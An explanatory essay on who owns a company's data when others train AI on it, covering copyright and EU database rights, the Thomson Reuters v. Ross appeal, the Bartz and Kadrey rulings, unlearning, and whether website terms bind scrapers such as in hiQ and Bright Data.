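# Who Owns a Company's Data When Another Company Trains AI on It

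## What a company claims when it says data is its own

When a company in a dispute over artificial intelligence says data is its own, it claims the right to decide whether others train AI models on data that it collected, hosts or keeps secret. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a developer tunes on examples during training. The examples come from news sites, discussion forums, collections of pirated books, purchased archives and business records, so large models depend heavily on material that another company had first. This originating company, which collected, hosted or produced the data, may or may not legally own it.

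*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright alone. Companies also sue over broken website terms, stolen trade secrets and unjust enrichment. An executive who says "that is our data" may mean that the company wrote it, paid to gather it, stores it, or released it under certain conditions. Only some of these are true of most data, though all four can be true of a newspaper's articles.

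### Six kinds of data

| Kind of data | Who made it | Who holds it | Who can exclude others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts on a website, such as prices or opening hours | Nobody made the facts; the site's operator gathered them | The operator, and anyone who saved the page | The operator can block visitors from its servers, but has little hold on a fact once it is out |
| Users' posts on a platform | The users | The platform, and anyone who saved the posts | The users, through copyright; the platform, through technical blocks and its terms |
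| A company's own editorial content, such as news articles | Its staff and freelancers | The publisher, its licensees and its readers | Usually the publisher, through copyright and paywalls |
| Confidential business records | The company's staff, customers and machines | The company, and anyone it trusts with a copy | The company, for as long as it keeps the records secret |
| Know-how in employees' heads | The employee, usually on the employer's time | The employee | The employee, by keeping quiet; the employer, for some of it |
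| Outputs of an AI model | The model, in response to a user's prompt | The user, and the provider if it keeps logs | The provider, through its terms and by closing accounts; the user, by not publishing |

The gap between who makes data and who holds it is widest for users' posts. Reddit, a discussion site, licenses its users' posts to Google for about $60 million a year. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) explain in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that platforms acquire these rights through their terms of service (the standard conditions a service sets for its users), in return for a free or subsidised service. Reddit controls access to the posts but does not own the copyright in them. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that this is why Reddit made no copyright claim when it sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in June 2025 for using the posts without a licence. Reddit relied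 instead on its user agreement and on claims such as unjust enrichment.

A publisher has a stronger claim, but it too is selling what other people wrote. Of 24 major training-data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only 7 paid the original creators. In the other 17, the money went to intermediaries such as News Corp, whose deal with OpenAI is worth more than $250 million over five years. News Corp's journalists got no share. At *Le Monde*, union pressure won the journalists a quarter of the revenue. Salaried journalists have at least been paid for their work, while Reddit users have had only the use of the site.

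Know-how is even harder to claim, because employees take it with them when they leave. The startup Mercor has a stake in this question because it pays professionals to produce training data for AI developers. Its chief executive argues that the knowledge in an employee's head belongs to the employee, a view that TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* calls more generous than many enterprises would accept. But Mercor has also advertised for a startup's technology chief or co-founder who could authorise access to a working codebase, which is a company record rather than knowledge in someone's head. In *Jane Street Wants Its Secrets Back*, the finance columnist Matt Levine writes that a trading system someone rebuilds from memory at a new firm probably still belongs to the old one. He is less sure about smaller things, such as the skill of noticing that a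 company has missed a deadline in its bond contract.

An AI model's outputs are an unusual case, since no person wrote them. They matter because developers use them to train new models, a practice called distillation.

### Rights against everyone and rights against whoever promised

Suppose a lift repair company keeps a file of ten years of breakdowns. It gives a copy to a customer, who promises not to share it. The customer then sells the copy to an AI developer. The repair company can sue the customer for breaking its promise.

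Suppose instead that the file leaks and a stranger finds it on a public forum. The stranger promised nothing, so the repair company has no contract to enforce against them. It would need a property right, which holds even against people who never agreed to anything. A car's owner, for example, can recover the car from a thief they have never met. In legal terms, contract rights are *in personam* and bind only the parties, while property rights are *in rem* and bind "the rest of the world" (Merrill and Smith, 2001, *The Property/Contract Interface*).

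On March 30, 2026, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. The data allegedly included source code and video interviews with experts, according to ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. Mercor's contracts could not bind someone who found those files but had never signed a contract with the company.

The law resists letting companies create new forms of property by contract, so a company may not be able to bind everyone by writing "this data is our property" into its agreements. Merrill and Smith explain that the parties to a contract can study its unusual terms and adjust the price, but outsiders cannot. If any two parties could create a new form of property, everyone else would have to check everything they touched for unfamiliar rights. Contract law therefore lets people agree on nearly anything, while property law recognizes only a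 short list of standard forms. The argument applies strongly to training data, because a developer that gathers billions of pages would have to check each one.

Someone who made no promise about data may still be liable for causing another person to break theirs. In *Data Property*, Grimmelmann and Mulligan (2023) imagine a farmer who gives rainfall figures to a climate research organisation on condition that it keeps them confidential. The organisation passes them to someone considering buying the land. The organisation is liable for breach of contract. The land buyer may also be liable, for wrongly interfering with a contract, but only if the buyer knew of the contract and meant to cause the breach.

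Under the law of restitution, which makes people give up unjust gains, a third party who paid for wrongly copied data may generally use it unless they knew about the wrong. Grimmelmann and Mulligan defend this limit. Without it, anyone who wanted to reuse an old book or a table of facts would first have to trace how each earlier holder got it, and a right in data would become a permanent form of intellectual property.

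A company therefore often needs a different legal claim for each party it blames. Scale AI, a firm that prepares training data, alleged that a sales employee who left for Mercor had taken more than a hundred confidential documents. It sued the employee for breach of contract and Mercor for misappropriation of trade secrets, as TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor* reports. A co-founder of Mercor denied that the company had used any of Scale's data.

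### No general property right in data

US law has no general property right in data as such. *No One Owns Data* (Determann, 2019) separates the content of information from the related things that people can own: a written work, a database, the chip that stores a file, the machine that the file describes. For example, someone can own a thermometer and the notebook that records its readings, but not the fact that it was nine degrees on Tuesday. According to Determann, existing laws "deliberately refrain from granting property rights in data". Quartz (2026) reports that no jurisdiction gives individuals property rights over their personal data either, only a patchwork of privacy, intellectual property and contract rules.

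Anna Kazlauskas, who runs the data company Vana, told Quartz that when you park your car, "the parking lot doesn't own your car". The comparison has some force against platforms, but a car can be in only one place, while data is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. If an AI developer copies the breakdown file, the repair company still has it.

US courts disagree about whether a company can sue for conversion of its data. Conversion is the old civil wrong of taking or destroying another person's goods. In 2007 New York's highest court extended it to electronic records, in a case where an insurer had cut off a former agent from emails and customer data stored on the insurer's computers. Courts in Tennessee and Georgia have refused to follow, as Grimmelmann and Mulligan recount. Courts that accept that data can be converted must still decide whether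 copying is enough. A federal court in Washington state let one such claim proceed in 2011 although the plaintiff had never lost its records, but a North Carolina court held in 2017 that the plaintiff must lose access. AI developers copy data without deleting the original, so the North Carolina rule would leave an originating company with no conversion claim against them.

Grimmelmann and Mulligan want the law to recognise property in data, but the right they propose would protect people against deletion and lockout and add no protection against copying. If a customer in a bookshop picks up a USB drive from the counter and copies the shop's private inventory list, the shop can already sue, probably under trade secret law. If the shop puts a page for every book on its website, a competitor may download the pages and rebuild the same list, because the shop consented to that by publishing them.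 Determann opposes any new property right, arguing that it would stifle free speech and science. Although they disagree about property in data, the two positions are close on copying, which is what the originating company complains about.

Copying can still do damage. A secret can lose its value when a rival learns it, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas observe that sellers can charge more for exclusive data. They add that overuse can spoil data in practice. If the questions of a test leak into training data, for example, the test stops measuring much. But in these cases the holder loses an advantage over others, which is much harder to treat as a stolen object.

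### What training does with the data

Training an AI model begins with copying data. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* describes the usual sources: web pages that automated software has copied in bulk, or "scraped", ready-made datasets, licensed archives, and what a developer's own users have typed. Scraped material made up 82% of the training mix, by weight, for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

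The developer then uses software to clean the copies, removing duplicates, poor pages, and debris such as "next" buttons and like counts. Sometimes the software also removes the name of the author or owner, so the text that reaches the model no longer shows whose it was.

Only then does the developer adjust the model's numbers, called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office gives a miniature example, a formula that predicts a company's sales from its advertising. It might start with a guess:

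sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000

Software compares the formula's predictions with past records and changes the two numbers until the errors shrink, ending perhaps at:

sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500

The past records shaped the 50 and the 7,500, but nobody could recover the records from those two numbers. A language model works the same way, but with billions of weights. Given the words "There are few", it assigns a probability to every possible next word. When the training text continues with "people", the software adjusts the weights so that "people" becomes slightly more probable. When another text continues with "sights", the software adjusts many of the same weights again.

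This is why a company cannot simply retrieve its data from a trained model. The model does not store the breakdown file in a separate place. Lemley and Cooper stress that even the people who build models typically do not know what a model has retained or where. They quote the former head of Stability AI, who boasted in 2022 that his company had squeezed a hundred terabytes of images into a file of two to four gigabytes, which is at least 25,000 times smaller than the originals and so cannot contain them all.

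A model can contain some of the text it was trained on. Researchers say that a model has memorised a sequence of words when training makes that sequence overwhelmingly probable. Lemley and Cooper report that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated what was effectively a verbatim copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Whether a model contains a given text depends on both the model and the text, so "the model only learned patterns" and "the model contains our data" are both too strong as general claims.

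Removing data from a trained model is no easier. The rigorous method is to retrain the whole model without it, which *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) calls impractical for models of any significant size. Training Meta's Llama 2 70B once took about 1.7 million hours of processor time. Methods that need less computation alter selected weights, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), which Cooper also co-wrote, warns that removing information from the weights gives no guarantee about what the model will later produce.

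In July 2026 a US court gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books, though Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several appeals have followed. The Authors Guild says the settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and all copies made from them. Anthropic also stated that it had not trained any of its commercially released models on those files, so the parties did not have to work out how to remove a book from a model.

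### The contract framing and the moral framing

People who argue over training data often disagree about what would make using it wrong. Under the contract framing, using another company's data is wrong only if it breaks an agreement that binds the user. Under the moral framing, data can rightfully belong to someone or be wrongly taken, whatever any agreement says.

Suppose a small firm's staff call thousands of restaurants every year to ask whether a wheelchair fits through the bathroom door. The firm posts the answers on a free website with no terms of use and earns its money from advertising. An AI developer copies the list and trains an assistant on it. The assistant answers the question directly, so people stop visiting the website and the firm closes. Under the contract framing, the developer did nothing wrong because there was no agreement to break. Many people would still feel that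 the developer had taken years of the firm's work without paying for it.

Levine sets out both reactions in Money Stuff (2025). He has a lot of sympathy for writers who say that AI companies remix their words, get rich and threaten their livelihoods, and ought to pay. He also gives the opposing argument, that people who publish on the internet should expect to be read and even hope to influence their readers, as other people's reporting influences his own columns. Which argument is stronger depends largely on whether training is more like reading or reselling. The restaurant list looks closer to reselling, because the assistant replaces the site.

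Suppose the same firm sells its list to a hospital under a contract that forbids any machine learning. A hospital clerk trains a small model on the list to catch duplicate entries, uses it for an afternoon and deletes it. Nobody outside the hospital sees the model, and the firm loses no sale. Under the contract framing, the hospital has wronged the firm, while the developer who ruined the firm still has not. Under the moral framing, the answer depends on why promises matter. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is wrong only when it causes a loss will see no wrong here, but someone who thinks a promise binds for its own sake will object, if only mildly.

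Who can complain also depends on the framing. In a contract claim, it is whoever made the agreement, which in the Anthropic dispute is Reddit. The people who wrote the posts may have the better moral claim, against the AI developer and perhaps against Reddit too.

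## Copyright and database rights in a company's content

Copyright is the closest thing to ownership of data because a company can enforce it against people who never agreed to its terms. A newspaper, for example, can sue a stranger who copies its articles. But copyright protects only what an author created, and much of the data companies call their own is information they gathered.

### Effort alone earns no copyright

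The leading US case is about a telephone directory published by Rural Telephone Service, a small phone company in Kansas. Feist Publications wanted Rural's listings for a larger directory that covered the areas of eleven phone companies. The other ten sold Feist a licence. Rural refused, and Feist copied its listings anyway, including four fictitious entries that Rural had added to detect copying.

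Some lower courts had protected directories as a reward for the labour of compiling them, a theory known as "sweat of the brow". The US Supreme Court rejected that theory in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) and ruled for Feist. A work earns copyright only if its author made it independently and with at least a little creativity. A directory's compiler records phone numbers but doesn't create them, and listing every customer in alphabetical order takes no creativity. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that it may seem unfair for others to use a compiler's work without paying. But the Court held that the Constitution requires originality, so Congress cannot remove the requirement by amending the Copyright Act.

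Someone who compiles facts can have copyright in an original selection or arrangement of them. For example, a list of the fifty best restaurants for a first date reflects creative choices, so a rival may not reprint it, though the rival may copy any address on it. A firm that phones every restaurant in town to ask about bathroom doors has made no such choices, and the answers it collects are facts, so anyone in the United States may copy them.

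Even the author of the first-date list has limited protection against an AI developer. If the developer copied the whole list for training, the author has grounds to sue over that copying. But an assistant that tells users where one restaurant is, or whether it takes bookings, reproduces nothing the author created.

### The European right that rewards investment

The European Union does protect the effort of making a database. A 1996 directive lets the maker stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting them. The right lasts fifteen years, and a substantial new investment can start a new term. Like copyright, it applies even to people who have no contract with the maker. But only makers based in the EU can hold it, so an American company has no such right in a database it makes in the United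 States.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the database right in 2004. The British Horseracing Board spent about £4 million a year on a database of horses, riders and races, and the bookmaker William Hill used its lists of runners online. The court held that "obtaining" data means seeking out information that already exists. Deciding which horses will run in a race creates new information, so money spent on that does not count towards qualifying for the right. The court ruled the same way on football fixture lists that day. One reason for this distinction is that only the organiser of a race can produce the list of runners, so a right in the list would create a monopoly that no rival could avoid by compiling the list independently.

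A firm that phones restaurants to ask their opening hours obtains data, while a restaurant that sets its own hours creates it. The distinction is harder to make for measurements, because a sensor in a lift could be recording an existing fault or producing new data. The EU's Data Act has since settled that question for connected devices by excluding the data they generate from the database right.

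In a 2021 case about a search engine that copied job advertisements, the Court of Justice held that copying infringes the database right only if it threatens the maker's chance of recovering its investment. An AI assistant that replaces the restaurant website would threaten that. But since 2019, EU law has let anyone with lawful access copy texts and databases for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use, for instance in a machine-readable notice. The EU's AI Act treats this exception as relevant to AI training, since it requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such reservations. The restaurant firm posted its list with no conditions, so it might well lose in Europe too.

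The EU's database right has probably not led companies to build more databases. When the European Commission evaluated the right in 2005, it called the economic effect unproven. An industry directory listed 3,095 databases from the EU for 2004, against 3,092 for 1998.

### How Westlaw's headnotes reached Ross

Like Feist, the legal research startup Ross Intelligence wanted material that a larger company had compiled, was refused a licence, and used the material anyway. But the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against Ross on September 29, 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the case as the first copyright dispute over AI training to reach a US appeals court.

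The material came from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Nobody owns the court opinions on Westlaw, but its editors add headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in each opinion. Clicking on a headnote takes the reader to the corresponding passage. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) writes in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the editors are instructed to keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language, but also to make it understandable to someone who has not read the opinion.

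Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross to build a search engine that would take a legal question in plain language and return relevant passages from about ten million court opinions. Ross had the opinions but lacked examples of questions matched with good and bad answers, which the engine needed to learn to recognize good answers. Thomson Reuters would not license Westlaw for this purpose, so Ross turned to a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Reuters v. ROSS*.

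LegalEase and a subcontractor, Morae Global, wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. They used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

Suppose a judge writes, "Having taken the March rent with full knowledge of the subletting, Mr Hale cannot now be heard to complain of it." A Westlaw editor might summarize this in the headnote "A landlord who accepts rent after learning of a breach gives up the right to evict for that breach." The memo writer then asks, "Does a landlord who accepts rent after learning of a breach give up the right to evict for that breach?" and marks the judge's sentence as a great answer. Thomson Reuters alleged that the questions were essentially headnotes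 with question marks at the end.

Ross's customers saw only passages from public opinions, never the headnotes. Contractors wrote the memos, but Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for their copying, so the judges did not have to decide when a developer is responsible for what a supplier copied. Buyers of training data now try to check for this risk in advance. Thomson Reuters also accused Ross of interfering with a contract, but its copyright claim did not depend on a contract.

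### Why the headnotes were original

Ross argued that headnotes, like phone book listings, involve too little creativity for copyright protection. Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing* reports Ross's argument that industry conventions dictate what a headnote looks like, and that editors who must follow a court's language as closely as possible are not creating anything. Ross could point to a 1998 decision in which another appeals court found too little creativity in other parts of the same publisher's case reports.

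The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had compared an editor to a sculptor who decides which parts of a block of marble to keep. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* explains that, on this view, even a headnote that quotes a court verbatim could be original, because the editor chose which words to quote.

The Third Circuit did not go that far. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), the judges found enough creativity in deciding which points of law mattered and how to express them. They left open whether a verbatim headnote would qualify, because none of the headnotes at issue was verbatim. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared the texts and found 2,243 for which no reasonable juror could doubt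 the copying, and the ruling covers only those.

### Why Ross's use was not fair

Copying an original work is lawful in the United States if it is fair use. Under the Copyright Act, courts must weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market or value.

**Purpose.** A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose or adds something new. Ross said that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas Ross used them only to train software. The judges looked at what that software was for and found that both companies used headnotes to help researchers find relevant law. Brinsa quotes the opinion as therefore calling Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

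Ross relied on earlier cases that had allowed copying inside a technical process. In one, Google scanned whole libraries to build a book search. Searching for books is different from reading them, and the search could lead people to buy them, whereas Ross's engine sent nobody to Westlaw. In another line of cases, software companies copied a rival's code because they had no other way to make their programs work with it. The court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying," since Ross could have written its questions from the ten million opinions it already held and used headnotes because that was quicker.

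**Nature of the work.** Courts protect novels more than factual writing. Thomson Reuters had published the headnotes and they were largely factual, which slightly favoured Ross.

**Amount.** ROSS Intelligence (2025) said in its petition to appeal that it had used 0.076% of more than 28 million headnotes, or about 21,000. The judges instead considered whether Ross had taken more than it needed, and found that it had because the opinions were available for free. They also treated each headnote as a complete work. A company therefore cannot show that it copied little just by citing the size of the database.

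**Market effect.** Ross compared itself with Westlaw in its advertisements and charged similar prices. Its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. The judges found that this factor favoured Thomson Reuters.

Direct competition mattered so much because it affected three of the fair use factors, not only the market one. Ross wanted its product to do the same job as Westlaw, so its purpose was not new, and the judges therefore saw little reason for it to copy any headnotes when it had the opinions. Ross would have had a far better defence if it had used the same memos to study how legal English has changed since 1900, even though it would have copied just as much.

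The judges also said that good faith, to whatever extent it still matters in fair use, weighed against Ross. The company had tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms, and one of its employees had asked about an account while posing as a solo lawyer.

### The limits of the ruling

At the oral argument before the Third Circuit (2026), Ross's lawyer said that the case called into question "the core technology of the AI revolution". Judge Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The opinion notes that Ross's engine was not generative AI, because it returned existing passages rather than writing new ones. The judges did not decide whether the numbering system that organises Westlaw's headnotes is original, because Ross had never challenged it in its briefs.

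Lawyers expect others to test the reasoning on generative AI soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Kevin Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning should concern companies sued over generative AI, though he writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. He is probably right about some defendants. A company that trained a chatbot on headnotes and sold it to law firms as a replacement for Westlaw would be hard to distinguish from Ross, even though the chatbot writes its own sentences. The developer of a general-purpose model that can also plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet has a better argument that the model's purpose is new.

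Ross asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on December 2, 2026. Ross now plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*. The Supreme Court grants only a small fraction of such requests.

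### The objection that a point of law has few wordings

Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only one or a few ways, because owning the words would in effect mean owning the idea. Dave Hansen writes in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got merger wrong and did a disservice to fair use. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes wide access to authors' work, had filed a brief for Ross. IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company’s Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes the nonprofit's warning that the trial judge's reasoning could deter researchers who copy material to extract facts from it.

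The merger argument is strong for headnotes. An editor who has to state a rule accurately, briefly and in language close to the judge's has few options. "A landlord who accepts rent after learning of a breach gives up the right to evict for that breach" could lose a word or two, but larger changes may misstate the rule. If Thomson Reuters owns the copyright in that sentence, others may struggle to state the rule.

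The best reply comes from Ross's own expert, who found that the editor's wording differed significantly from the judge's in the batch the 2,243 headnotes came from. So there were at least two ways to express each point, and anyone was free to use the judge's. A memo writer could have started from the judge's sentence about Mr Hale and written a question about it. This reply seems strong enough for the headnotes in the ruling. It would fail for a headnote whose wording barely differs from the opinion's, a case close to the question the judges left open.

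The matches that Westlaw's editors had made between points of law and the passages behind them may have been more useful to Ross than the headnotes' exact wording. Ross needed to train its engine to identify which passages answer which questions. If LegalEase had thoroughly rewritten every headnote in its own words but kept those matches, the engine would probably have learned much the same thing. Thomson Reuters would then have had a weaker case. It could have claimed that the selection of points and passages was original, but that selection would have been closer to the facts in *Feist*.

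### Books, piracy and market harm

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the training of large language models in June 2025, two days apart. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Llama, which Meta had trained on books from pirate libraries. Both judges found that training was highly transformative, because the models could do many things a novel cannot. They disagreed about piracy and harm to the market.

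| | Ross | Bartz | Kadrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the copies | Headnotes, through a contractor | Pirated files and purchased books | Pirated files |
| Purpose | Against the developer | For it on training; against it on the pirated library | For the developer |
| Nature of the work | Slightly for the developer | Against the developer | Against the developer |
| Amount | Against the developer | For it on training; against it on the pirated library | For the developer |
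| Market effect | Against the developer | For it on training; against it on the pirated library | For the developer, because the authors lacked evidence |
| Result | Not fair | Training fair; keeping a pirated library not fair | Fair on this record |

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup treated acquiring books and training on them as separate uses. Anthropic could scan books it had bought and train on books, but it had no right to build a permanent library from pirated files, even if it later trained on some of them. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria judged the downloads together with the training they served. He thought piracy might still matter, for example if Meta's downloads had helped the pirate sites, but the plaintiffs had not shown that they had.

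Under Alsup's approach, a publisher can charge a developer for access to a book but not for training on it. A developer that buys one copy can train on it without paying anything more, so the publisher earns only the price of that copy.

The pirated books cost Anthropic far more. A US court can award between $750 and $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, without proof of loss, if the owner registered the copyright in time. The settlement covered about 482,000 books, so Anthropic could have owed between about $360 million and $72 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book before lawyers' fees. Because this payment settled a piracy claim, it is a poor guide to what a training licence is worth. The settlement also covers only past conduct, and it left Alsup's ruling on training without review by a higher court. The appeals that followed its approval in July 2026 concern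 the settlement itself.

The writers who sued Meta in *Kadrey* claimed two kinds of market harm, and Chhabria rejected both. They said that Llama could reproduce their books, but the experts could not get it to produce more than about fifty words from any of them. This does not hold for every book, since Lemley and Cooper report that a Llama model produced nearly all of a Harry Potter novel. The writers also said that they had lost the fees Meta would have paid for a training licence. Chhabria found this circular, because they could charge for a licence only if the law already gave them the right to forbid training. In *Ross*, by contrast, Bibas had counted harm to a potential market for training data. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* notes that Thomson Reuters made the same argument on appeal. Thomson Reuters also had a simpler argument, which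 was that Ross wanted its subscribers.

Chhabria thought the authors had overlooked a better argument. A model trained on romance novels could help people produce endless new ones, which could crowd human authors out of the market even if none copied an existing novel. He expected this "market dilution" to defeat fair use in many cases, and stressed that Meta had won only because these authors had offered no real evidence of such harm. The U.S. Copyright Office had supported a similar theory the month before.

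Alsup rejected the argument that training harms authors by leading to more competing works. He reasoned that teaching schoolchildren to write well also leads to more competing books, and that copyright was never meant to protect authors against that. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. He is right that the scale is different, but the books in his example copy nothing, and copyright usually does not protect authors from that kind of competition. The Third Circuit did not have to choose between these views, because Ross offered a direct substitute for the service it had copied from.

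### What copyright lets a company call its own

Copyright gives a company a reliable claim to only one of the six kinds of data, its own editorial content. It protects the wording of that content but not the facts reported. A developer may not be free to copy a newspaper's report of a factory fire, but anyone may repeat that the factory burned down. The claim is strongest against a product that serves the same purpose as the newspaper, and weaker against a general-purpose model.

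In the United States, nobody owns the public facts on a website. An EU company that spent heavily on collecting such facts may have a database right, but anyone with lawful access may still copy them for automated analysis unless the company has expressly reserved that use.

Users usually own the copyright in their posts, and a platform typically has only a non-exclusive licence to them. In the United States, only a copyright owner or someone with an exclusive licence can sue for infringement, so a platform such as Reddit cannot sue over its users' posts.

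Copyright covers only part of a company's confidential records. An employer normally owns the copyright in the manuals, reports and source code that its staff write at work, but copyright does not cover the temperatures, prices and breakdown dates in them. A company must register a US work before it can sue for infringement, but few companies register internal documents, and most would rather rely on secrecy.

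Copyright does not protect know-how in an employee's head, because it excludes ideas and methods and covers only what someone has written down or otherwise recorded.

A model's outputs usually lack copyright protection for a different reason, which is that US law requires a human author. An appeals court in Washington, D.C. confirmed this in 2025, when it ruled that a computer scientist could not register a picture because he had listed his AI system as its sole author. A person who creatively edits or arranges the outputs can own the copyright in that contribution, but the company that runs the model gets no copyright in text the model generated by itself.

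## How website terms bind a company that scrapes

Companies often rely on their terms of service to protect data that copyright does not cover, such as the restaurant firm's facts about bathroom doors. A contract can forbid copying that copyright law would allow, but lawsuits over scraping often depend on whether the company whose software visited the website agreed to its terms.

Suppose the restaurant firm adds short, staff-written reviews of each restaurant to its free website, along with terms that forbid automated copying and AI training. If an AI developer copies the site, the firm must first show that the developer had notice of the terms, meaning that it knew or should have known about them. The firm must also show that the developer did something that counts as assent, and that a clause covers what the developer did. If the developer broke that clause, the firm still has to prove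 damage and ask for a remedy that a court can give, such as money or an order to stop.

### Notice and assent

A visitor who ticks a box marked "I agree" has been notified of a website's terms and has accepted them. Lawyers call this clickwrap, and courts generally enforce it, even against people who never read the terms. Ropes & Gray cites a 2022 case in which Meta won a contract claim against BrandTotal, which had scraped data from Facebook and Instagram.

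Most websites use browsewrap instead. They link to their terms, usually at the bottom of the page, and treat anyone who uses the site as having accepted them. Courts are reluctant to enforce browsewrap because people can use a site without noticing the link. They will enforce it if the visitor actually knew of the terms, or if the page displayed them so prominently that a reasonable person would have looked. Some sites take a middle course, called sign-in wrap, by stating near the sign-up button that opening an account means accepting the terms. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) quotes a California judge who wrote that such cases depend on "fine gradations of text, color, location" and other context.

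It is hard to say whether a website's terms bind a company whose crawler never logs in. The crawler requests a page, saves the text and follows the links, so no one clicks a button to accept the terms or sees the footer that links to them.

Atkinson argues that a website's terms should often bind a company that scrapes it with a bot. A bot is a tool, and a company is as responsible for what its bot does as a construction worker is for what their hammer hits. Bots typically copy every page of a site, including the terms. The company then has its own copy, which Atkinson counts as actual notice even if the site hid the link well. A company that programs its bot to skip the terms page also has notice, because it must know the terms exist. If the bot misses the page for some other reason, Atkinson says courts should ask whether a reasonable human visitor would have noticed the terms.

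Atkinson is right that a company should not escape a contract by sending software instead of an employee. But the claim about actual notice goes further. A developer that stores three billion pages may have a copy of one site's terms without anyone at the company knowing. And if the bot reaches the terms after copying nine thousand other pages, it is hard to see how the company agreed to anything before copying those.

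The argument that a site's terms bind a scraper is much stronger when the scraper keeps coming back. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's software queried a database of website owners every day to find sales leads, and the terms appeared only after each answer. Verio admitted that it knew the terms but said it had never agreed to them. A federal appeals court in New York compared it to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand and sees the price only on the way out, an excuse that works on the first day but not for someone who returns daily. In 2021 a Texas court applied similar reasoning to the travel site Kiwi.com, which kept scraping Southwest Airlines' fares after the airline wrote to it about the terms.

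A website owner who knows who is scraping its site can therefore improve its position by sending a letter. The scraper might reply that it has read the terms and rejects them. It could point out that the fruit seller owns the apples, while the website's owner often does not own the facts on its pages and has left them open to everyone. A court that followed *Register.com* would probably answer that the scraper was free to stay away. I don't expect every court to agree, because that view lets a company impose a contract on someone who has expressly refused it.

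### hiQ, Bright Data and the importance of an account

hiQ Labs sold employers predictions about which of their staff were likely to leave, based on public LinkedIn profiles. In 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ to stop scraping and tried to block its bots. LinkedIn relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization". hiQ went to court to keep its access.

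In April 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that hiQ had probably not broken that law. The judges distinguished computers that anyone may visit from computers that require permission, for example through a password. Anyone may view public LinkedIn profiles without permission, so LinkedIn had no permission to withdraw. The US Supreme Court had already narrowed the law in 2021, when it held that the law does not cover people who misuse information they are entitled to obtain.

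The case continued, and in November 2022 the trial judge, Edward Chen, found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. As a LinkedIn customer, hiQ had accepted the agreement, which barred members from copying profiles with bots. hiQ's contractors had also used fake profiles to log in. The two companies then agreed to a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and an order that barred it from scraping LinkedIn. The April ruling alone is therefore not proof that scraping is legal.

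Chen also decided *Meta v. Bright Data* in January 2024, this time in the scraper's favor. Bright Data sells scraped data and scraping tools, and Atkinson notes that Meta itself has been a customer. Bright Data had Facebook and Instagram accounts and had accepted terms that forbade automated collection. But those terms governed a person's "use" of Meta's services, and Chen read them as not covering someone who views public pages while logged out. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Meta also argued that the ban continued after Bright Data closed its accounts. Chen rejected this argument because it would have barred a former user for life from doing what anyone without an account could do.

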